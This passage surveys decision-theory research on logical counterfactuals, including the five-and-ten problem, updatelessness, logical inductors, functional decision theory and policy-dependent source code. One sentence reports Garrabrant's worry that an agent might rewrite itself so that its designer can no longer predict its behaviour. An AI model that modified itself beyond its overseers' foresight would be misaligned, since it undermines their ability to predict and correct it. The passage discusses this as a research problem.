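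Exploration only confirms this. In the Newcomb-like variant, exploration misled the agent because the predictor could not foresee it. Garrabrant assumed that the predictor here can foresee exploration and also knows exactly what the agent would do if given a false value of b, but the agent still prefers the $10.

An agent that never learned b would do far better. It would have to take the same bill in both cases, and it would find that the $5 earns 55 on average and the $10 only 10. Knowing b therefore lowers the inductor agent's average earnings by 45, although the best use of that knowledge would have raised them by 2.5.

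Garrabrant granted that the problem may seem contrived but thought that real cases come up all the time. People who know no secret may still refuse to say so, even when this hurts them socially, so that their silence gives nothing away when they do know one. He also worried about an agent that has not yet learned b but foresees that it will take the $10 either way. Such an agent might want to commit itself to the $5, or rewrite itself to follow a different decision theory, and its designer could then no longer predict its behavior from the original theory. UDT avoids this. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that compares whole policies never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself, provided that its payoff depends only on how it ends up behaving.

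UDT also solves Garrabrant's problem for an agent with an ordinary prior. The agent assigns probability one half to b = 1, compares the four averages in the table, and takes the $5 only when b is 0.

### No earlier state to return to

Now let b be the parity of a distant digit of pi. Omega announces that the digit is even, says it would have paid the agent if the digit had been odd, and asks for $10. The agent can check the digit itself. Under UDT, the agent would decide from the state it was in before it knew the digit, but neither of the usual kinds of agent has a suitable earlier state.

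A Bayesian agent gets its current beliefs by updating a prior on evidence, so it can recover the prior by setting the evidence aside. But a logically omniscient prior already gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 0, so the agent has no evidence about the digit to set aside.

A logical inductor was uncertain about the digit at first, but its later prices do not come from conditioning its early prices on the theorems proved since. The early prices can also be almost anything, and Demski and colleagues call this substitute for a prior "terrible". An agent that committed itself to the policy those prices favoured would be choosing its policy arbitrarily.

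An agent could fix its policy just before it learns the random bit, because the bit arrives at a definite moment. There is no such moment for a digit of pi, since the agent works out the digit through the same thinking that gives it sensible beliefs about everything else.

The chicken rule does not help with any of this, because the agent knows what paying would bring and has no spurious proof to block. In December 2018, a forum member asked which concrete problems about logical counterfactuals were still open. They could name only the five-and-ten problem, and as far as they knew, programs that cause a paradox on discovering their own output had already solved it. The mugging with a digit of pi is a good answer to that question. The remaining problem is to make UDT work with logical uncertainty.

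An early attempt relied on a reformulation of logical induction, which *Universal Inductors* offered as a basis for a version of UDT that is updateless about logic. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains that the plan failed because these inductors supply a state that is uncertain about which logical theory holds, while the agent needs one that is uncertain about the results of computations. An agent can be unsure which axioms are true and still be sure of the digit, since any reasonable set of axioms determines its value.

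### Averaging over many digits

In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski asks whether a solution to the problem of untaken actions would also provide updatelessness. He assumes a trustworthy method for working out what the agent would have earned with a different strategy, which solves the five-and-ten problem "by decree". This is not enough for the mugging, because the method would correctly show that paying Omega gains the agent nothing when the digit is even.

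Demski therefore looks at a sequence of muggings, one for each digit of pi. In this version Omega asks for $100 and pays $10,000. About half the digits are even, so always paying averages about $4,950 and always refusing averages $0. His agent, which follows *average decision theory*, has a finite list of strategies. In each round it calculates what each strategy would have earned on average over the problems so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another one's average is higher by more than a small margin ε.

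He proves that the agent's average payoff ends up within ε of the best listed strategy's if each strategy's average payoff converges and any two strategies that eventually always agree have the same long-run average. The second condition means that early mistakes don't affect the long-run average. If a single early decision does have a permanent effect, the agent ignores that effect when it chooses.

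A larger weakness is that the designer has to choose the sequence. If it contained only positions where the digit is even, paying would lose $100 every time and the agent would learn to refuse, even though the situation it faces would be the same. Demski compared the sequence to UDT's prior and suggested choosing the broader sequence when in doubt, though he did not expect anyone to find a universal one.

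A commenter said the averaging introduced artificial logical uncertainty. Demski agreed but distinguished this from unlearning a particular fact. His agent uses its latest and best beliefs and only pretends not to know which problem in the sequence it is facing.

### Letting an early inductor choose the policy

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) does without the sequence. An agent facing problem n first runs its inductor for a much shorter time, f(n), such as the logarithm of n. It uses those early prices to choose a policy, a program that reads the later prices of day n and returns an action. Occasionally it explores by trying a random policy.

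This agent takes the $10 in the plain problem. It also pays Omega, as long as the digit is too hard for the early inductor to compute, because the early prices give odd and even about equal weight. And it leaves the $1,000 in a form of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is weaker than the agent. The agent could work out exactly what this predictor will do, and taking both boxes would then look better. But if f(n) is small enough, the predictor can simulate the early choice of policy and respond to it, so leaving the $1,000 has the higher expected payoff at the early prices.

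Stuart Armstrong asked in the comments whether the agent could simply commit to ignoring the coin. Demski replied that facts don't all divide into those to ignore and those to act on, and that an agent should ask how it wants to respond to each piece of information. Garrabrant's problem supports Demski's view, since an agent that ignores b averages 55 and one that responds to it correctly averages 57.5.

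Demski nevertheless called the method "just a dirty trick". It does not get the agent across the troll's bridge, because the early inductor also finds the Löbian proof eventually, however slowly f grows. The method also gives no guidance on choosing f. The agent refuses to pay if f grows so fast that the early inductor computes the digit, but if f grows too slowly, the agent chooses its policy using early prices that are still chaotic.

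Richard Ngo later suggested using an even earlier inductor to choose how the agent uses the early one. Martín Soto answered that extra layers protect the agent from learning too much but leave more of the decision to an inductor that has learned very little. He argued that the problem has no general solution, because having chaotic prices is the same thing as having learned too little. An agent can know which facts to learn and which to avoid only if it has already thought about them or was lucky with its prior. Demski preferred to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about.

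By 2019 he had also become more doubtful about UDT itself. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that UDT offers no conceptual tools for problems where several agents must coordinate, and suggests that this gap is connected to its difficulties with logical uncertainty.

### Early beliefs that can answer later questions

More recently, researchers have tried to build an early state worth consulting. In 2023, Soto and Demski proposed extra conditions on an inductor's beliefs that were enough to define a version of UDT. Demski and colleagues later judged that version "not a very good one".

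*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* observes that the early self cannot have considered every question in advance, so it must be able to think about new ones when asked. To keep it from computing the digit after all, the post proposes giving it thinking time proportional to the length of the question. "The trillionth digit of pi" is short, so the early self has no time to compute that digit, and the agent pays. If Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the early self sees the answer at once and the agent keeps its money. The agent would also refuse to pay if Omega named the billionth digit by counting up to it aloud, since the early self would then have time to finish the calculation.

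One reader objected that the amount of computation is irrelevant, and that what matters is whether Omega really had not worked out the digit beforehand and really would have paid. It is fair to ask this of anyone who proposes such a bet, but even an agent that trusts Omega cannot see the benefit of paying unless it has a state of belief in which the digit is uncertain.

An ordinary logical inductor can't be used to answer a single question like this, because each price may depend on any other and the market computes them all together. The post's alternative arranges sentences in an infinitely tall hotel, with sentences of length n on floor n. Traders carry their money up from the ground floor. Their bets on a sentence can depend only on prices from that sentence's floor or lower ones, on the same day or earlier. The inductor can then compute the price of any sentence, however long, in a finite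 number of steps.

This means the prices of short sentences can no longer respond to longer ones, which blocks some of the arguments that would make the agent's expectations consistent. Traders also can't keep prices sensible at every height, because money they take to a high floor is unavailable lower down for a long time. The post concludes that early beliefs about extremely distant questions will be "total garbage", and that a later self should ignore early selves that expect its choice to have no effect on them.

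Demski and colleagues address the problem of bad early beliefs with a variation on the mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If Omega bases its reward on what the agent would do after the particular flips it saw, UDT estimates the bias from those flips and pays only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, UDT pays whatever flips it saw. So UDT acts on the evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning takes that evidence into account. If an agent could treat its computations this way, it would act on most of what it had worked out, and bad early beliefs would do less harm.

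To define this, they need a logical counterpart of an observation, and they propose the agent's complete state of belief. But at any time an inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be too long to have a price itself. In unpublished work, Eisenstat added rules for the sentences too long to trade, so that the inductor's price changes count as ordinary Bayesian updates again. This supplies something like the missing prior, but not yet sensible expectations for each policy under that prior. Demski and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that a few more consistency conditions would supply those expectations, such as believing each instance of a general statement at least as firmly as the statement itself.

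### A known rule without the beliefs it needs

More accurate beliefs would not help the agent in Garrabrant's problem. It knows b and correctly believes that taking the $10 brings $5 more in both cases, yet it would have earned $45 more if it had never learned b. When b is a random bit, a different decision rule solves the problem completely, because an agent with an ordinary prior can use UDT.

When b is a digit of pi, the same rule lacks the input it needs, which is the expectations of an agent that has not computed the digit but is sensible about most other things. The logical induction criterion does not guarantee that an inductor ever passes through such a state. The obstacle here is a gap in the theory of logical uncertainty, which was not the case for the agents that search for proofs. The agent needs both a new rule and a new kind of belief, so this case fits Demski's early description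 of the fault as lying in the combination well.

However, the gap has little to do with accuracy, and a better theory might not close all of it. If Soto is right, no general principle determines which of its computations an agent should ignore. The agent's designer would have to decide that, much as the designer of a Bayesian agent has to choose a prior.

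## An agent with a separate rule for what would happen

The agents so far judge a bill they don't take by what they can prove or believe on the assumption that they take it. Many people who work on the problem think this is the mistake. To compare its options, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took the $10. Neither the logical "if" nor a conditional probability expresses that, so on this view no theory of belief alone will help.

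*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Given that a rational agent took the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer.

One forum member blamed spurious counterfactuals on attempts to use the logical "if" as a counterfactual "if" in order to reuse existing proof systems. They expected almost any other design to avoid the problem. Another member pointed out that an agent certain of its choice faces a division by zero. The first then accepted that the problem was broader than they had realised, but still thought it was confined to particular designs.

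### Swapping in a program that takes the $10

The simplest separate rule replaces the agent in the model with a program that takes a given action, then computes what the universe pays. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggested something similar with numbered decisions. In 2021 a LessWrong user wrote the idea out as a change to the two programs in *Embedded Agency*. Simplified, it reads:

```
Do(agent, a):
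    a program like agent, except that it returns a at this decision

A():
    for some time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "U(Do(A, 5)) = x and U(Do(A, 10)) = y"
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U(agent):
    if agent returns 10: return 10
    if agent returns 5:  return 5
```

U now takes the agent as an input, so A can work out what U pays when U runs a different program. The sentences A tries to prove no longer contain an "if". In the original derivation, "A = 10 → U = 0" was true because A did not return 10. But "U(Do(A, 10)) = 0" is false whichever bill A takes, because U runs a program that returns 10. PA proves no falsehoods, so A never finds a proof with x > y, whatever order it searches in, and it takes the $10. An agent with two choices can also nest the substitution, by considering a version of itself that is fixed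 at the first choice and reasons as usual at the second.

One reader agreed that the proposal works here but called it basically the intervention used in causal decision theory, which says an agent should choose the act with the best effects. A causal agent evaluates each option by setting its own act to that option, letting everything the act causes change with it, and holding the rest of the world fixed. The reader doubted that the proposal would handle the harder problems that proof-searching agents were meant to solve, such as those in which someone simulates the agent. The proposal's author replied that it was meant only to get very simple decisions right when an agent reasons about itself.

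### A copy in another room

Yudkowsky and Soares use a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. The two sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

Let p be the agent's probability that her twin cooperates.

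| What the agent changes when she compares options | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | What each twin ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own act only | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | $1,000 |
| The result of the reasoning they share | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the first row, defecting is better by $1,000 whatever p is. In the second row, the mixed outcomes are impossible, because the twins can't reach different conclusions by the same reasoning.

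Whether the substitution above gives the first row or the second depends on how U is written. If U runs the program it receives for both prisoners, Do replaces both and the agent cooperates. If the text of U already contains the twin's program, Do replaces only one of them and the agent defects. Both versions of U describe the same situation when the agent is A. A designer could insist on replacing every copy, but copies can be hard to recognize. One might be in another programming language, or be part of a predictor's calculations. One forum member described the whole problem of logical counterfactuals as working out what it means to replace every instance of a program that can appear in modified but equivalent forms.

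### Changing the function instead of the act

Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose the output of the mathematical function it computes, wherever anyone computes it. The theory relies on a relation that the journal paper *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls "subjunctive dependence". Implementations of the same function give the same result for logical rather than causal reasons, and the agent assumes they would still agree if the result were different. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other.

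Yudkowsky and Soares state the theory as a small change to the causal one. Leaving out observations, the two rules are

causal: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(ACT = a)),

functional: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)).

V is the payoff, P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The operator "do" sets a variable and cuts the arrows leading into it, as in a Bayesian network. ACT is the agent's physical act, and FDT(P, G) is a variable for the output of her decision function.

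In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the function's output has arrows to both the act and the prediction. Setting the output to "one box" gives an expected $990,000, and setting it to "both boxes" gives $11,000. An agent that is almost sure it will take one box gets the same two numbers. In the problem with the two bills, an agent using the rule sets the output to 10 and calculates a payoff of 10, even if it was certain of returning 5. In the cosmic-ray example, damage to the circuits does not depend on the function's output, so the rule holds the probability of damage fixed.

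The strongest evidence that this needs more than good probabilities comes from the smoking lesion, another standard puzzle. It imagines a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy it and usually gives them cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 and survival $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the probability table for Newcomb's problem also fits this one once the variables are renamed. Yet their agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in this one, because the predictor reasons about her decision function and the lesion does not. That difference appears only in the graph. If both choices are right, a rule that uses only those probabilities must get one of the problems wrong. Some evidential theorists reject the comparison, arguing that an agent who notices her own urge to smoke learns nothing further about the lesion from smoking.

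The theory doesn't include a method for constructing the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator "true" that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which that sentence holds. An agent could then estimate how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They write that it is "not clear how to define" such an operator, so they require the graph as an input. They call inferring the graph's dependencies from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in the theory, and aren't sure that it can be done with graphs of this kind. They also mention that some people hope to condition directly on the function's output, which would require logical uncertainty in the broad sense, with probabilities conditional on false logical sentences.

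### What the agent has to forget

The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the missing operator. Its main example is Parfit's hitchhiker. An accurate predictor finds the agent stranded in a desert and takes it to town only if it predicts the agent will pay on arrival. Rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. The agent is now in town and has to decide whether to pay.

Cutting the arrows into the decision is not enough, because the agent knows that it is already in town. It would be safe either way, so paying would only cost it 1. It pays only if it also forgets everything downstream of its decision, including the rescue. Then paying brings 999 and refusing brings 0. Causal decision theory never had to specify this step, because the effects of an act lie in the future and the agent hasn't observed them yet. The two steps can be combined in four ways:

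| Cut the arrows into the decision? | Forget what is downstream? | Does the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |

The third row is ordinary conditional probability. The post doesn't choose between the second and fourth rows, but shows how they differ with a strange kind of blackmail. The agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether it dies. The agent burns the money under the fourth row but not under the second.

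The choice between the $5 and the $10 seems to favour the second row. A's source code determines its output. An agent that keeps this link, and has worked out that the code returns 5, gives taking the $10 probability zero, so it still has to divide zero by zero to evaluate that option.

To build the graph, *Operationalizing FDT* starts from an intuitive guess and checks it against the agent's probabilities. If one fact affects another only through a third, then once the third is known, learning the first should not change the probability of the second. This check is uninformative if the agent already knows all three facts, because their probabilities are all 0 or 1. The post suggests using probabilities from before the agent knew them, perhaps the earlier prices of a logical inductor, but gives no definite procedure.

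Its other suggestion is to treat two facts as dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined, because the proofs then share some steps. The post would extend this to heuristic arguments, since people often become confident of a fact without a proof. The method would work even for facts the agent already knows, and it uses proof lengths differently from the conjecture that Eisenstat refuted. But a commenter objected that it can detect only positive dependence, because proving one fact can't make another harder to prove, even though learning one fact can make another less likely.

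A complete list of dependencies may still not determine which way the arrows in the graph point. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* gives the example of a man in the Montague gang who brawls with the Capulets. Perhaps he brawled because he was a Montague, but if the brawl was an initiation ceremony, it made him one. Cutting the arrows into the brawl has different results in the two cases. *Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges the difficulty but expects real graphs to be rich enough to rule out most of the wrong ones.

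The post defends its use of logical causes with another problem about copies. Someone runs a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two of the copies press a button, and loses $1 for each copy that presses. A causal agent expects the other two copies to either both press or both refrain. Its own press wouldn't change whether it gets the $1,000 in either case, so it refrains, even though it would get $997 if all three pressed.

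In the comments, one reader thought that a causal agent able to randomise could follow the best policy. Another tested this with a prize of $5, for which the best probability of pressing is about 0.887 and the average payoff is about $2.16. An arithmetic error led this second reader to conclude that a copy could then do better by never pressing. In fact, if the other two copies follow the best policy, every probability of pressing is equally good for the third. So a causal agent that already follows the best policy can keep following it, but it can also settle on never pressing.

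Another commenter objected that the post requires a decision theory to give the right answer for the right reason, yet rejects causal decision theory by listing answers that its author dislikes.

### A different choice, so different source code

Taylor (2020), in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, argues against looking for a theory of impossible worlds. If A returns 5, a world in which A returns 10 contains a contradiction, and sufficiently careful reasoning about that world can prove any statement.

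Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. An agent is uncertain of its action until it acts, and until then it can compare material implications. This brings back spurious counterfactuals. Taylor accepted that such an agent probably needs the chicken rule and so has trouble with the troll's bridge.

Taylor came to prefer the second alternative, policy-dependent source code. One program can't produce two different policies. So if an agent has read its source code, A, and A takes the $5, the agent should consider taking the $10 by supposing that its code is a different program, B. A world in which B takes the $10 is consistent, and a proof that A returns 5 implies nothing about B, so the agent can evaluate the $10 without a chicken rule. This also answers the money-maximiser argument, because an agent that supposes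 it takes the $5 should conclude that it isn't a pure maximiser, not that the $5 is worth more.

Demski replied that worlds with different code might differ in other ways too. Suppose the agent has faced the two bills many times and has learned to take the $10. A world where its code takes the $5 despite this experience may be very different from the real one. In that world, the $5 bill might be likely to bring a payoff of 100, and the agent would take it for that reason.

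Demski then sketched how this could go wrong repeatedly. For each number N, he imagined a version of the agent with an exception in its code that makes it take the $5 if it has done so in at most 1/N of its rounds. If a tenth of the worlds that produce such agents are extremely lucky, a lucky world probably turns up by about N = 10. Whenever the agent's share of $5 rounds fell to a tenth, taking the $5 would then look like evidence of living in the lucky world. The agent could therefore never learn to take the $10 more than about 90% of the time. Demski admitted that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason.

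Taylor answered that a world in which a pure maximiser takes the worse option is even stranger, and compared the case to the smoking lesion. She expected an agent of this kind to have much in common with one that uses conditional probabilities. She seems to concede part of Demski's point here, since the agent would again treat its choice as evidence about what kind of world produced it.

Another commenter objected that nothing determines which program B is, and Taylor agreed. One reader proposed using a program exactly like A except at this decision, the same substitution as in 2021. This excludes the lucky worlds, but the agent must still decide whether the copies and the programmers change too.

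Demski suggested following Hájek in treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios of unconditional probabilities. He claimed that an agent could then use conditional probabilities and still avoid both the five-and-ten problem and the troll's bridge. The solution would then be part of the agent's beliefs instead of a separate rule, but the ordinary laws of probability would no longer determine the conditional probabilities the agent needs.

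Perhaps agents construct counterfactuals, so no method has to discover the correct ones. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent's hypotheticals as tools it makes from its beliefs, like notes on scratch paper. Another forum member went further, arguing that counterfactuals had to be at least partly a human construction because the philosopher David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are real seemed absurd. Choosing between ways of constructing them then means imagining what would follow from each, which is itself counterfactual reasoning.

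A commenter on Taylor's post was content to leave this choice to the designer. To consider what would have happened if a vase had not broken, the designer deletes "the vase is broken" from the machine's knowledge and then adds the opposite. Several deletions may be possible. Letting the designer choose among them is reasonable for a vase, but in the twin's dilemma the choice is worth $999,000 to each player, and a designer would want some reason for it.

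### Expected utility plus logical inductors

In 2017 Demski wanted to justify expected utility and the laws of probability together, by showing how an agent that violated either could be exploited. The standard arguments for expected utility assume that an agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability. The standard argument for those laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are certain to lose, but this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Logical induction, the theory of logical uncertainty that Demski and his colleagues had found, weakened the betting argument to cover only efficiently computable traders. He hoped a similar weakening would produce a decision theory for agents that are uncertain about logic.

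Garrabrant was not optimistic. He argued that weakening the betting argument had worked for logical uncertainty because logical uncertainty is probability theory for agents with limited resources. But he thought the theory of agents that are part of their own world is more than expected utility theory for such agents. If Demski succeeded, he would have preferences over worlds that contain the agent. Garrabrant thought this was very far from a solution, and not much more than existing expected utility theory and logical inductors could already provide.

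Demski answered that he understood the foundations of expected utility less well than he would like. He was hoping for something smaller, a theory that stayed consistent over time without a setting for how long to run the inductor. His policy-selection method later that year still needed such a setting.

Garrabrant's doubt looks justified for the plain combination, since his own inductor agent maximises expected utility and can still take the $5. But Demski's hope had some basis, because his 2023 theory with Oesterheld and Conitzer uses a criterion for agents much like the one for inductors. Its agent learns to take the $10, though the theory has no account of what an untaken action would have yielded.

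### Which other facts change with the choice

A separate rule is enough by itself to solve the plain five-and-ten problem. The agent that runs U on a program returning 10 needs no probabilities for logical sentences, and better knowledge of logic would not change its choice. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion can have the same table of probabilities but call for different choices, better beliefs could not replace the rule either.

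The rule needs more information when the agent faces a twin. Suppose the other prisoner runs an unfamiliar program, and the agent assigns probability r to its computing the same function as her own. Otherwise, she expects the other's act not to depend on hers. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000r − 1,000 more than defecting, so she should cooperate if r is above one in a thousand. Whether two known programs compute the same function is a logical fact that she may not have time to work out. A theory of logical uncertainty in the narrow sense should provide a good estimate of r.

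But the other program might resemble hers without computing the same function. She would then have to estimate what it would return if hers returned something else, and one of the two outputs she compares is impossible. She can't get that estimate from the probability that the programs are identical. She needs either a graph that somebody has already drawn or probabilities conditional on false sentences, which Yudkowsky and Soares did not use.
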